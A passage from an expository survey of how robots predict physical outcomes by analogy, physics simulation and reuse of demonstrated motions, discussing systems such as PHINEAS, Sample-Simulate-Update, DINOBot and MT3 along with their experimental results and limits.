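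AMBR could then form an expectation. When everything that a remembered relation connects has a counterpart in the present situation, but the relation itself has none, AMBR copies the relation into the present. Here it copied "the bone is behind the middle one". Perception can directly check some copied relations, such as whether two objects have the same colour, but not what lies behind a cube. So AMBR also copied the remembered cause of finding the bone, which was going to the middle object, and this set off the movement. The dog started moving before the program had matched all the objects, and at least one more pairing formed afterwards.

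Petkov and colleagues ran two further experiments on attention. In one, they switched off the transfer of expectations and gave the program the same scene six times, with four old episodes in memory. They changed only which features of the scene received attention.

| Features that received attention | Episode recalled |
|---|---|
| The three balls | 2 |
| The three colours | 4 |
| Which object was left of which | 3 |
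| Neighbouring objects and the three colours | 4 |
| Only the concept "green" | 2 |
| "Same colour" and "unique colour" | 2 |

The other experiment used eight scenes and 50 versions of the memory, each with different random links from concepts to stored examples. The program ran on each scene with each version twice, once with attention on colour and once on shape, for 800 runs. With attention on shape, it chose episodes almost at random, because the objects within every stored episode had the same shape and shape could not distinguish the episodes. It clearly tended to choose certain episodes for certain scenes when attention was on colour.

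One scene had a green ball between two green cubes. The program usually recalled the episode with three green objects, but quite often it made a less obvious choice, an episode with one white ball and two black ones. It had paired the two cubes, which shared a shape, with the two black balls, which shared a colour. This similarity is relational because the pairs have in common only that the members of each pair match.

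These experiments measured which episode the program recalled, not how often the dog found a bone. The researchers encoded the scenes by hand because the robot had no perception of its own. The prediction about the brick also relied on a physical law, that heat flows from hot to cold, whereas no such law links bones to the middle cube. Such an analogy works only if whoever hides the bone follows a pattern, and a single episode can't show whether there is one.

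### Learning the physics by analogy

A robot could also use a remembered behaviour to build a general theory and predict from it. Falkenhainer's program PHINEAS worked this way when it explained the behaviour of a hot brick in cold water by analogy with flowing water. It found the earlier example by looking in its index under two quantities that approach each other and meet, where the only entry was water flowing between two containers.

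The analogy implied that something flows from the brick to the water, but PHINEAS had no candidate for it, so it assumed an unknown substance. In the remembered water example, the substance that flowed was a liquid, but the program's stored knowledge ruled out a solid brick containing a liquid. To resolve the contradiction, it created a new kind of matter, not known to be solid or liquid. In the resulting theory, which is close to the old theory of caloric, an object's temperature depends on how much of the substance it contains, and the substance flows from hotter to colder objects.

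PHINEAS checked this theory by running a simulation, which might not have reproduced the observed temperatures if the mapping had been bad. But the program had searched for a theory that explained these observations, so the match is little evidence that the theory holds in situations the program hadn't seen. Falkenhainer (1987) points out that taking the analogy further would yield new predictions, for instance that heat, like matter, is conserved. That prediction is false, since friction produces heat. PHINEAS observed but did not run experiments, and the part of the program meant to revise a failed theory was not fully working in the 1990 version.

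PHINEAS had a sensible way of choosing between explanations. It ranked highest those that needed only small assumptions about the scene. Explanations that needed new processes ranked lower, those that needed new vocabulary lower still, and those that needed a new kind of thing, such as an invented substance, ranked last. If a beaker emptied into a vial through an unknown object, for example, PHINEAS could simply assume that the object was a pipe.

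*Analogical model formulation for transfer learning in AP Physics* (Klenk and Forbus, 2009) tested analogy on physics problems like those in the Advanced Placement exam for American high-school students. The program started with some mathematical knowledge and a large store of everyday concepts but no physics equations. It learned by storing worked solutions. Given a new problem, it retrieved a similar one, mapped it with SME, and used the candidate inferences to decide which equations and assumptions applied. An ordinary equation solver then solved the equations.

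One stored problem is to find how far a ball dropped from a 200-metre building falls in four seconds, which is about 80 metres. The Educational Testing Service, which administers the exam, wrote problems that differed from the stored ones in six ways and ran the first test itself. The program received 20 worked solutions and then took short quizzes. The table shows its scores on the first quiz. It always scored zero without the 20 solutions, because it had nothing to copy from.

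| What changed | Example | Outside test | Rerun after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers | 500-metre building, three seconds | 88% | 100% |
| The numbers, with a different outcome | 80-metre building, five seconds | 50% | 100% |
| The question | How long does it take to fall 80 metres? | 25% | 100% |
| Extra, useless information | The ball weighs 5 kg | 88% | 100% |
| The objects | A crate falls off a cliff | 88% | 100% |
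| Two problems combined | An astronaut throws a ball up, then drops it from a building | 44% | 75% |
| Average | | 63.8% | 95.8% |

The second row is a good test of prediction. A ball would fall 125 metres in five seconds, but this one hits the ground after 80 metres. The stored solution ends by comparing the distance fallen with the height of the building. This step changes nothing in the original problem, but carrying it over lets the program detect the early landing. The remembered equation alone would give the wrong answer.

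Klenk and Forbus traced most of the failures in the outside test to errors in how people had written out the problems, weak algebra and limits on search. They repaired these, added a rule that rejected values in the wrong units, and reran the test themselves on the same problems. The 95.8% score therefore shows how well the method can do with clean input, while 63.8% is the better guide to how it would do on problems its builders have not worked on. In the rerun, retrieval and mapping made no errors. The remaining failures came from a rule for checking inferences, which rejected some valid ones in problems set on different planets.

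All the problems came from four types, which cover about a fifth of the mechanics questions in a typical exam. The program received them in formal logic, so it did not have to interpret English or diagrams. With so few types in memory, finding a good match is much easier than it would be for a robot with 100,000 episodes.

Klenk and Forbus (2013), in *Exploiting persistent mappings in cross-domain analogical learning of physical domains*, moved to new domains. Their program knew the mechanics of motion in a straight line and had to learn about rotation, electricity and heat. In one pair of problems, a racing car of 1,500 kg accelerates at −5 m/s², and a coil with an inductance of 0.3 henries has 75 volts across it while the current rises steadily for two thousandths of a second. The equations have the same form:

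$$F = m\,\frac{\Delta v}{\Delta t} \qquad\qquad V = L\,\frac{\Delta I}{\Delta t}$$

Force corresponds to voltage, mass to inductance, and speed to current. The car needs a force of −7,500 newtons, and the current reaches 0.5 amperes. The program finds these correspondences by comparing worked solutions in both domains, which share general steps such as choosing an equation and substituting values. It then carries over equations, tests them on the problem, and saves the successful correspondences to constrain later analogies. Given a suitable example, it transferred the necessary knowledge 78% of the time. Finding the example was the hardest step, as it was for the students with the fortress story.

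A robot has no worked solutions for most of what it sees. *Learning Naïve Physics Models and Misconceptions* (Friedman and Forbus, 2009) describes a program that learned from 17 short sequences of sketches with simple captions, such as a child pushing a toy truck. The program turned them into qualitative descriptions and compared examples of pushing, moving and blocking to find what they shared. It kept only patterns that met a 90% reliability threshold, which produced six rules. One rule is roughly that when one thing pushes another that it touches, the pushed thing moves in the direction of the push.

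Friedman and Forbus then asked the program whether a table pushes up on a book lying on it. In an earlier study, 33 of 73 students had correctly said that it does, and 40 had said no. The program also said no, because its rule predicted that the book would move upwards if the table pushed it, and the book doesn't. Four students had given the same reason. The program explained that gravity pushes the book down, the book pushes the table, and the table blocks the book, which resembles what other students had said.

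The aim was to model how people come to hold such beliefs, and the match is encouraging, though it rests on one question and on sketches the researchers chose. The rules are only partly useful for a robot. They correctly predict that a book or a mug will stay where the robot puts it. But they only represent whether a table blocks an object, not how much weight it can bear, so they can't predict that a flimsy shelf will collapse under a full pot of beans.

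## Checking an idea in a physics simulator

A robot can infer from an episode with a ladle that the mug should go in under the beans and come up level, but not how fast to lift the mug or how far it can tip before the beans slide out. A physics simulator can estimate both by moving a model of the scene forward in small time steps, if it has the shapes, weights and positions of the objects.

Finding a good scoop by simulation alone would be slow. Describing a scoop takes at least six numbers, such as the three coordinates where the mug enters the pot, its tilt on the way in, its tilt on the way out and its speed. Ten values for each give a million scoops, and simulating them all at one minute per run would take almost two years. It makes more sense to draw a few candidate actions from memory and use the simulator to estimate what each would do.

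### Whether people predict this way

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, propose that people have an "intuitive physics engine" similar to the software that moves objects in video games. Forbus and Gentner had doubted that people run detailed simulations, because nobody can predict the shape of a coffee stain. The newer proposal partly avoids this objection because its simulations are noisy. In this account, people don't know exactly where everything is or what might nudge it, so they simulate the scene several times from slightly different starting points. The coffee could land on the rug in every run but leave a different stain each time.

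In simplified notation, a person's judgement is an average over $n$ runs:

$$\text{judgement} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} Q\big(\Phi(s_k)\big)$$

Here $s_k$ is one guess at the present scene, $\Phi$ simulates what happens next, and $Q$ computes the answer from the result. If the question is whether a tower of blocks will fall, $Q$ is the proportion of blocks that fell. Answering a different question about the same tower requires changing only $Q$.

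In the main experiment, 13 people saw 60 towers of ten blocks each and rated on a seven-point scale whether each would fall. Battaglia and colleagues ran the same towers through a standard physics engine and fitted two amounts of noise to the ratings. The first was uncertainty about each block's position, fitted at 20% of the block's shorter side. The second was a possible outside force, about as strong as a light tap. They kept these values in the later experiments, but allowed stronger forces when the question was about someone bumping a table. The results table shows how closely the model's answers correlated with people's, and what happened when the model ignored one feature of the situation.

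| Question | Full model | Reduced model | What the reduced model ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the tower fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 | Uncertainty |
| In which direction? | 0.80 | 0.61 | Uncertainty |
| Will it fall, if some blocks are ten times heavier? | 0.80 | 0.63 | Differences in weight |
| In which direction, with the same blocks? | 0.78 | 0.41 | Differences in weight |
| Which colour of block will mostly fall off a bumped table? | 0.89 | 0.68 | Obstacles on the table |

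One tower looked precarious but was balanced, so an exact simulation left it standing. Almost any small shift would topple it, and the noisy model gave it a high probability of falling, while participants were confident that it would fall. Battaglia and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings without any physics, using visible features of the towers such as their height, but this worked less well in every experiment. They estimated from the variation in each person's answers that people use only about three to seven simulation runs per judgement.

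### Objections and replies

Davis and Marcus (2014), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, accept that people sometimes simulate, but argue that simulation is a small part of physical reasoning and often a poor way to get an answer. If somebody shakes a closed box full of objects, each extra object makes the simulation harder, but a single rule is enough to conclude that they all stay in the box. The same rule applies to an eel in a closed tank, although few people know how eels swim. In one study, people watched a ball bounce around a table and predicted which of two targets it would reach first. A simulation model fitted most of their answers, but when the layout meant that the ball had to reach one target first, people gave the right answer much earlier than the model did.

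Davis and Marcus also object that people make mistakes an accurate simulator would not make. Many people draw a badly wrong path for a pendulum's weight after the string is cut, but they do much better when asked to place a bucket to catch it, although the physics is the same. People also misjudge balance beams, which are simpler than towers of blocks. Davis and Marcus argue that the theory makes no general predictions until somebody can say which problems people simulate. They add that most of the evidence consists of people's answers, which people could also reach by using a formula instead of simulating.

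The critics later added experimental evidence. *Limits on the use of simulation in physical reasoning* (2019) reports that people often lose track of which object is which and put physical events in the wrong order. They also rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone, which can't be true. For instance, they may think it more likely that ball A hits ball B and B reaches the goal than that B reaches the goal. In *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (2021), Davis, Marcus and colleagues also accuse the field of choosing problems that suit physics engines. Battaglia and colleagues open their paper with a stack of dishes and a badly packed grocery bag, but tested towers of rectangular blocks.

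*Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, by Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, replies that the famous mistakes mostly come from abstract diagrams or questions about principles, which people may answer with a different mental system. To save effort, people may also simulate only the objects that seem relevant. If the question doesn't mention ball A, they leave it out, and B then has less chance of reaching the goal in their simulation. *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning* found an excellent fit between a model of this kind and people's judgements. This answers one objection well, but a theory is harder to refute if it lets people use another system or leave out objects.

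Researchers on both sides now seem to be moving towards the view that people combine simulation with heuristics or abstraction. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation-Heuristics Dual-Process Model for Intuitive Physics*, asked people how far they would have to tilt a container to pour out marbles. Simulation matched people's answers in the simpler cases, but a linear rule matched them better when the simulation would have taken too long. *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026) likewise treats simulation and abstraction as methods that people may blend.

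A robot can use a physics engine whether or not people have one in their heads, but some of the objections to simulation still apply. Somebody has to choose a suitable way to simplify the scene. For example, a model can treat a pendulum's weight as a single point if the weight only swings, but not if it also spins. Many kitchen processes, such as cutting and cooking eggs, are hard to model. Beans are easier, because a program can treat them as many small particles. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* uses this approach for liquids and notes that it can also represent piles of sand.

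Davis and Marcus don't think memory alone is enough either. Which memory is most useful depends on the question. If a flask of soup falls off a table, someone who has seen coffee spill but never soup can best predict where the soup will go from the spilled coffee, and what the stain will look like from soup dripping off a spoon. With towers of blocks, the most useful remembered tower may have three blocks where the new one has a single block, so a one-to-one mapping would miss the similarity. And if an open cup of coffee stands on a shaky tower, a person needs to combine memories of falling blocks with memories of spills. A simulator that models both blocks and liquids can handle this case without any memory of it.

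Smith and colleagues describe a program that could judge which of two colliding balls was heavier about as well as people, using memory alone. It compared each new collision with only 50 remembered ones. The researchers doubt that this would work for towers, because there are so many ways to stack ten blocks.

### Sample, simulate, update

In *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*, Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019) used a computer game called Virtual Tools to study how people find actions whose results are worth predicting. Each level is a two-dimensional scene with a red object, a green goal area and three oddly shaped tools. The player tries to get the red object into the goal by placing one tool somewhere in the scene, and can only watch once the physics starts. If the object misses the goal, the player resets the scene and tries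 again. Some levels require launching a ball, while others require propping up a platform or blocking a path.

Allen and colleagues asked 94 people to play 14 levels each. Players could move on from a level once they had solved it or after two minutes. On average, people solved 81% of the levels and made 4.5 attempts per level. Solution rates ranged from 31% to 100% across levels.

Allen and colleagues compared these players with a model named "Sample, Simulate, Update" after its three parts. To sample an action, the model picks a movable object in the scene and a position just above or below it, then chooses one of the three tools at random. This prior, or starting preference over actions, includes only the idea that a tool has to affect something that can move.

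The model then simulates the action four times, with random errors in the direction and force of each collision. It scores the action by how much difference the tool made:

$$R = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{tool}}}{d_{\text{no tool}}}$$

Here $\bar d_{\text{tool}}$ is the red object's smallest distance from the goal, averaged over the four runs, and $d_{\text{no tool}}$ is what its smallest distance would have been if the player had done nothing. Suppose a ball left alone would pass 10 cm from the goal, and in the four runs it comes within 4, 2, 2 and 0 cm. The average is 2 cm, so the score is 0.8. If the score is above a threshold, the model tries the action in the game. If it has considered more than five actions without finding a good one, it tries the best one so far.

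After each simulation and each real attempt, the model updates its probability distribution over positions for each tool, shifting it towards actions that scored well. To avoid getting stuck on similar actions, it sometimes draws a new proposal from the original prior instead.

The model needed about as many attempts as people, averaging 4.24 per level to their 4.48. Across the 20 levels, its solution rates correlated with people's at 0.86 and its numbers of attempts at 0.71. Allen and colleagues then made ten new levels, recruited 50 new players and left the model's settings unchanged. On these levels, the correlations were 0.95 for solution rates and 0.85 for attempts.

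They also tested versions with a part missing or replaced, and measured how well each one matched people's progress over successive attempts.

| Version of the model | First 20 levels | Ten new levels |
|---|---|---|
| No prior: considers actions anywhere | Worse | Worse |
| No simulation: tries its proposals directly | Worse | Worse |
| No updating: learns nothing from attempts | Worse | No reliable difference |
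| Learns the physics better, not which actions work | About the same as no updating | No reliable difference |
| A trained network replaces prior and simulator | Worst, barely above chance | Worse |

The network in the last row had practised on 4,500 randomly generated levels, but its design dates from 2015, so its failure is weak evidence about what current networks could learn from the same practice. The prior and the simulator mattered in both experiments, which supports the division of labour. Updating clearly mattered only in the first experiment.

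The model never looks up a past level, and memory could most obviously improve its prior. On one level, people tended to tip a container over by dropping something on it from above, while the model quickly found that placing a tool underneath works better. Experience misled people here, but in other cases it would help. Allen and colleagues sketch a level in which one tool fits exactly into a hole, which many people notice at once. The model solves it only 10% of the time because it can't detect the fit without simulating it. Another level requires the player to launch a ball over a barrier first. The model solves it 8% of the time because it can't set an intermediate goal and keeps pushing a nearer ball towards the target. A robot that remembered an episode with a similar barrier could start by launching the ball.

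### From one medical kit to a plastic tub

*Analogical Generalization of Actions from Single Exemplars in a Robotic Architecture* (Wilson, Krause and colleagues, 2016) combined a remembered action, a physics simulator and the matching program SME in one robot. The robot, a two-armed PR2, started with a script for moving a medical kit by its handle. In the pick part of the script, the arm moves to the object, grasps it and lifts. In the place part, the arm moves sideways, lowers the object and lets go. The script also stated the intended result, that the object is at its destination.

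The robot can extend this script by imagining other situations. It has a list of variables it may change, including object variables, such as shape, size, mass, colour and type of handle, and action variables, such as which arm to use or whether to use both. Each new variant changes one action variable systematically and two object variables at random. The program builds each object from a sphere, cylinder or box, with or without a handle, and uses a default value for anything the demonstration did not specify, such as friction.

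A simulated copy of the robot then tries the script on each variant. If it can't carry out a step, the run ends with a low score. Otherwise the score depends on how well the result matches the goal, so moving an object half the required distance earns partial credit.

Next, SME compares each variant with the original script and with any other general scripts made so far. The program multiplies similarity by simulated success:

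$$\text{score} = \text{similarity} \times \text{simulated success}$$

If the score is above a threshold, the program merges the variant into the general script, keeping what the two share and dropping details that vary, such as colour. If the variant doesn't reach the threshold with any existing script, the program starts a new one from it.

Multiplying similarity by success can give a low score both to a dissimilar variant that works and to a similar one that fails. Suppose both numbers run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.6. Pushing the kit along the table might have a similarity of 0.5 and a success of 1, which gives 0.5. Grabbing a wide tub with one hand might have a similarity of 0.9 and a success of 0.1, which gives 0.09. Both fall below the threshold, so the published algorithm would start a new script from each. The first is a useful alternative method, but the second is a failure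 that the robot should discard or store as a warning. The program would need a separate check on success to tell them apart.

In the demonstration on the real robot, Wilson and colleagues replaced the kit with a small plastic tub that had no handle. The robot simulated five scenes in sequence in less than five minutes, then picked up the tub with both hands. The original script would have tried to grasp it with one hand and failed. The robot therefore changed how it acted, rather than only adjusting a position or an angle.

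Wilson and colleagues, however, chose the five scenes themselves, knowing that the tub would come next. They call the choice of scenes an open research question. The robot also had a list of workable grasp points for the real and simulated objects, and it recognized objects by comparing them with a database. The experiment therefore shows that the parts work together on one new object, but not that the robot could have discovered by itself that a tub needs two hands.

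A separate test, without the robot, checked whether the program sorts variants sensibly. Wilson and colleagues wrote 22 scenarios. Nineteen followed every step of the original script, and in the other three the robot pushed the object instead of lifting and lowering it. The program produced two general scripts, one for each method.

| | Pick and place | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 19 | 3 |
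| Actions in the general script | 9 | 7 |
| Average number of predicates in a scenario | 108.15 | 102 |
| Number of predicates in the general script | 98 | 97 |

The sorting was correct, but the test was easy because the two kinds of scenario had different steps. The general scripts also kept over 90% of the detail of an average scenario. Wilson and colleagues assumed that every scenario would succeed in simulation, so only similarity affected the result. Using simulated success to improve the scripts is the method's main new idea, and neither test shows whether it works.

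Simulation still has the practical advantage that the robot can run variants while idle and have a script ready before it needs one. Wilson and colleagues suggest doing this, including for variants that differ greatly from the original action.

### When the simulator is wrong

Roboticists call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the reality gap. Wilson and colleagues divide it into physics, objects and perception. A simulator only approximates real collisions. It has the exact shape and weight of each object, while a real camera sees only the near side of an object and can't see its weight. The simulated robot also never misreads the scene. In Wilson and colleagues' simulator, the gripper "becomes one" with whatever it grasps, which suggests that a simulated object can't slip from the hand. In experiments with FUNCTO, the system that learned tool use from one video, slips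 in the gripper were a common cause of failure.

Such errors carry over into what the robot learns. If the simulator gives beans too much friction, they heap up more steeply than real beans, and a mug that would spill half its load seems to carry all of it. The scoop then gets a high success score, and the program merges it into a general script.

Simulator errors do more harm when the robot tries many actions, because it has more chances to find one that works only in the simulator. Suppose the simulator is wrong about one action in ten, and the robot tests 100 scoops of which only five would really work. On average, 4.5 of the good scoops will pass, but so will 9.5 of the bad ones, so about two out of three scoops that pass will fail in the kitchen. If the robot instead uses memory to pick ten scoops, of which five would work, 4.5 good ones and 0.5 bad ones will pass, and nine out of ten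 that pass will work. Good proposals therefore save time and make the simulator's results more reliable.

A robot could partly protect itself against errors in the simulator by testing each scoop with several values for friction and for the position of the mug, and preferring a scoop that works with most of them. This kind of noise made Battaglia and colleagues' model rate the balanced tower as unstable, and a robot should probably treat it as unstable too. But varying the values doesn't help much if real friction lies outside the range that the robot tries, or if the simulator leaves out slipping, because all the runs will share the same error.

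More recent systems narrow the gap by building the simulator from the scene in front of the robot. *SIMPACT* (2025) describes a system that takes a single image with colour and depth and an instruction in words, then builds a simulation of the scene. A vision-language model uses the simulated outcomes to choose and revise its actions, without additional training. The system did better than general-purpose robot models on tasks that need fine physical judgement. *VLMgineer* (2025) also combines a vision-language model with simulation, but to design tools. The model proposes a tool and a way to use it, and an evolutionary search refines both in simulation by repeatedly varying the best designs. The resulting tools worked better than existing tools made by people, but this kind of search is also good at finding designs that exploit a simulator's errors.

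Building the scene from an image mostly reduces the gap between simulated and real objects. Compared with Wilson and colleagues' cylinders and boxes, the simulated mug can have roughly the right shape and be in the right place. But one image doesn't show the mug's far side, its weight or how slippery the beans are. The system has to guess these, perhaps from what the vision-language model has learned about mugs and beans. Another option is to replace the hand-written physics with a learned world model, which has errors of its own.

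A robot can also correct its simulator after a real attempt. If the beans slid out at a tilt where the simulator predicted they would stay, the robot can lower its estimate of friction until the simulation reproduces the spill. One of Allen and colleagues' alternative models similarly estimated the density, friction and bounciness of objects from how they had moved, but this brought no clear benefit. The physics in their game was easy to predict, though, and they expect such learning to matter when an object turns out to be unusually heavy or glued down. A robot that scoops a new kind of bean is closer to that case, and what it learns from its first failed scoop would help with every later one.

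## Reusing a demonstrated motion on a moved or reshaped object

If somebody only moves the pot of beans, the robot can repeat the ladle's motion relative to the pot, without a simulator or a new plan. This is a very simple form of analogy, in which the old pot corresponds to the new one and the hand's position relative to the pot transfers. Huang and colleagues call this geometric demonstration transfer, one of their four families of methods for using new evidence without retraining a network.

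### Moving the motion with the object

A pose is a position together with an orientation. Let $H_t$ be the pose of the robot's hand at moment $t$ of the demonstration, $O$ the pose of the pot at that time, and $O'$ the pose of the pot now. The hand's new pose is

$$H'_t = O'\,O^{-1}\,H_t$$

Each pose is a matrix, and multiplying matrices combines movements. $O^{-1}H_t$ is the hand's pose relative to the old pot, and multiplying it by $O'$ puts the hand in the same pose relative to the new pot.

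On a level counter seen from above, the robot takes the hand's demonstrated position relative to the pot, rotates it by the angle the pot has turned, and adds the pot's new position. Suppose the pot has one long handle, which pointed right during the demonstration, and somebody has since moved the pot and turned it a quarter-turn anticlockwise. Positions are measured in centimetres rightward and forward from the robot's base.

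| | Demonstration | Relative to the old pot | After the quarter-turn | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the pot | (40, 20) | – | – | (50, 45) |
| Hand at the start | (30, 20) | (−10, 0) | (0, −10) | (50, 35) |
| Hand a moment later | (36, 24) | (−4, 4) | (−4, −4) | (46, 41) |

The hand also turns by 90 degrees, so the ladle still enters from the side opposite the handle.

Vitiello, Dreczkowski and Johns (2023), in *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, derive this formula and show that the robot can use $O'O^{-1}$ without knowing $O$ and $O'$ separately. This product is the pot's movement between the two scenes, and it is the same for every moment $t$. The robot can estimate it from one image taken before the demonstration and one taken before the new attempt, without a 3D model of the pot.

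The formula works only if the pot stays still, because the robot estimates the pot's movement once, at the start. If the ladle pushes the pot 3 cm to the side, every later pose is 3 cm off. A robot could keep updating the estimate, but in Vitiello and colleagues' setup the arm often blocked the camera's view. The ladle also has to sit in the gripper as it did in the demonstration, because the formula gives the pose of the hand, not of the ladle. The formula also doesn't work for tasks such as pushing one object close to another, where the motion depends on the distance between two objects that the robot isn't holding. One demonstration does not show how the motion should change with that distance.

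The formula also doesn't account for the arm, the robot's surroundings or gravity. If the pot stands against a wall with its handle towards the robot, the hand's starting point may be inside the wall. If the pot is round and has no handle, the robot could scoop from another side, but the formula gives only one motion. Turning a pot on a level counter doesn't change which way is down, but if the pot leans by 20 degrees, the formula tilts the whole scoop by 20 degrees, and the beans may slide out.

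Small errors in the estimate often make the replayed motion fail. Vitiello and colleagues replayed demonstrations of ten household tasks about 1,500 times, starting the hand slightly off each time, and worked out what size of estimation error would have the same effect. An error of about 2 degrees in the object's rotation, or about 2 cm in its position, cut the average success rate to about 50%. The robot estimated the rotation about its camera, which was 80 cm away, so a 2-degree error shifted the hand by almost 3 cm.

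They then compared eight ways of estimating the movement on the real robot. The best succeeded in 78% of trials, although its average errors in simulation were above 9 degrees and 9 cm. Errors in rotation and position often partly cancel out. The best method always grasped a mug by its handle, but inserted a plug into a socket only 20% of the time. Success rates also fell as the object moved further from its position in the demonstration, because the camera saw it from a different angle. Vitiello and colleagues therefore recommend giving demonstrations in the middle of the workspace.

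### Retrieve, align, replay

In *On the Effectiveness of Retrieval, Alignment, and Replay in Manipulation*, Di Palo and Johns (2023) divide the reuse of a demonstration into three phases. The robot learns what it can do with an object from retrieval, where to act on it from alignment, and how to move from replay. Their next system, *DINOBot* (Di Palo and Johns, 2024), uses one network's image features for both retrieval and alignment.

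DINOBot uses a camera on the robot's wrist. A person moves the hand to a starting pose with a clear view of the object, and the robot takes a picture, then records the hand's velocities during the task. When the robot meets a new object, it finds the most similar picture among its demonstrations of the same kind of task, such as grasping or pouring. It matches small patches of the two pictures, keeping only pairs in which each patch is the other's best match. It uses these pairs to calculate how to move so that the new view lines up with the old one, and repeats this until the difference is small. It then replays the recorded velocities relative to the hand. For the same object, this has the same effect as the formula.

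Because the matching uses learned features, DINOBot can also line itself up with a different object. In one test, it had to grasp a can, put bread in a toaster and pour from a cup, each time with an object not seen in the demonstration. After one demonstration per task, it succeeded in 80% of trials, and in 76% with other objects around. A network trained on the same kind of features with ten demonstrations per task succeeded in 20% of trials, and in 7% with other objects around.

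The Imperial College London laboratory that built DINOBot also developed MT3 (Multi-Task Trajectory Transfer), described in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025). MT3 extends the method of Vitiello and colleagues to many tasks and, like DINOBot, starts by retrieving a demonstration. For each demonstration, the person again brings the hand to a suitable starting pose, and the robot records only what happens after that, along with a short description such as "scoop egg from pan". A head-mounted camera records colour and depth, and a segmentation program picks out the pan as a cloud of 3D points.

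Given a new request, MT3 first extracts the skill using sentence templates and keeps only the demonstrations of that skill. It therefore won't retrieve a demonstration of wiping a pan when asked to scoop from one, however similar the two pans look. Such a filter would have helped the robot that retrieved a cupboard because of a white mug, but the filter works only because a person names the task. Dreczkowski and colleagues also tried the language model Grok 3 for this step. It found the right skill for all six casually worded requests they report, including "the pancake is done, take it off the heat". When asked for a cocktail, though, it listed relevant skills in an order that made no sense.

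Next, a network converts each point cloud into a list of numbers that reflects the object's shape and pose, and MT3 chooses the demonstration with the most similar list. Matching the pose helps because the object's movement is easier to estimate when it has turned only a little. As a result, MT3 sometimes chooses a different pan in a similar pose over the same pan in a very different pose.

MT3 uses a network to estimate how the object has moved since the demonstration, then refines the estimate with a standard method for fitting point clouds. It applies this movement to the first pose of the demonstration, plans a path to the resulting pose, and replays the recorded velocities. No network has to learn the task itself, so a person can add a new task by adding a recording.

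### Compared with behavioural cloning

The usual alternative is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to reproduce the demonstrated actions. Dreczkowski and colleagues compared MT3 with a single network of this kind and with three hybrids. Each hybrid used separate methods for alignment and for the main movement, and at least one of the two was a trained network. In all, the robot made 3,450 attempts with 70 objects.

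In the first experiment, each method learned 12 tasks using 1 to 50 demonstrations per task. The robot then tried these tasks and eight similar ones with new objects. With three demonstrations per task, MT3 did better on both familiar and new objects than every other method did with 50. With fewer than ten demonstrations, the methods that separated alignment from the main movement needed about a tenth as much data as the single network.

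The gap narrowed as the number of demonstrations grew. The methods with separate phases improved quickly up to about 10 demonstrations and then levelled off, while the single network improved fastest between 10 and 50. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect the single network to overtake the other methods eventually, though their data do not show when.

The second experiment divided 150 demonstrations among 10, 30 or 50 tasks. With more tasks, MT3 did better on new objects, because it was more likely to have a similar one in memory. It did worse on familiar objects, because it more often had to choose between a similar shape and a similar pose. The single network improved on both. With 150 demonstrations over 50 tasks, it performed about as well as it had with 600 over 12. A network can combine what it learns from different demonstrations, whereas MT3 uses one at a time and can't produce a motion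 halfway between two.

The comparison also favored MT3 because its pose estimator had been trained separately on other objects, while the single network had to learn geometry and control mostly from the demonstrations in the experiment. A policy pretrained on many robots might have needed fewer demonstrations.

### A thousand tasks from one demonstration each

Dreczkowski and colleagues then gave MT3 one demonstration for each of 1,000 tasks. This took 17 hours, or about a minute per task. Each task pairs one skill with one particular object, so the nine versions of "scoop egg from pan" count as nine tasks. The tasks covered 534 skills and 402 objects. The robot attempted each task twice, with 5 to 20 other objects in view, varied lighting, and the target object in a new place and turned by up to 45 degrees.

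It succeeded in 78.25% of these attempts and in 68% of 100 further tasks with new objects of familiar kinds. The difference only roughly measures the effect of new objects, because the mix of tasks also changed. For example, pouring made up 9% of the original tasks and 14% of the new ones. Wiping, stirring, placing and grasping had success rates above 80%, since an error of a centimetre seldom matters in these tasks.

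An expert looked for the causes of the failures on the original tasks.

| What went wrong | Share of failures | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the object's movement | 23.9% | The method overlooks a kettle's small spout and turns the hand the wrong way round |
| Choice of demonstration | 22.3% | Another object partly hides the target, or the relevant difference is in a small part |
| Object in the hand | 20.2% | A tool sits differently in the gripper than in the demonstration |
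| Picking out the object in the image | 19.5% | The object is transparent or the scene is cluttered |

Dreczkowski and colleagues call choosing the demonstration the main challenge, although they counted slightly more failures from estimating the movement. Both methods rely mostly on an object's overall shape. When the robot had to swipe a card, for instance, it lined up its hand with the new cash register as a whole but missed the slot.

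Other failures occur because MT3 replays a motion without visual feedback, so it can't detect problems once it starts moving. For example, a book pushed into a backpack has to lift the flap, and two similar-looking flaps can differ in stiffness. Folding cloth requires constant adjustment. A person can check the alignment before the robot moves, because the robot can display the old and new point clouds overlaid.

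### Matching parts when the shape changes

If the new pot is 8 cm taller than the old one, the old motion may drive the ladle into its side, and it is unclear how to correct the motion. Suppose that in the demonstration the surface of the beans was 10 cm below the rim, and the ladle went 3 cm below the surface. In the taller pot, the robot can keep the ladle's distance from the surface or from the rim, but usually not both. It therefore has to decide which parts of the two pots should correspond, and the rigid formula doesn't determine this.

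*Task-Critical Part Alignment Improves Imitation of Object Interactions* (Hadjivelichkov, Ægidius and colleagues, 2026) modifies DINOBot to align only the part of the object that matters for the task. During the demonstration, the robot records which points on the target object come closest to the tool, and it later looks for matches only in that region. It also fits the movement to many random halves of the matched points and keeps the fit with the smallest error, so a few bad matches do less harm. Across seven real tasks, the two changes raised the success rate by 13.8%. The robot bumped into things less often, but it acted on the wrong place more often when objects were reflective, because the depth camera measures shiny surfaces badly.

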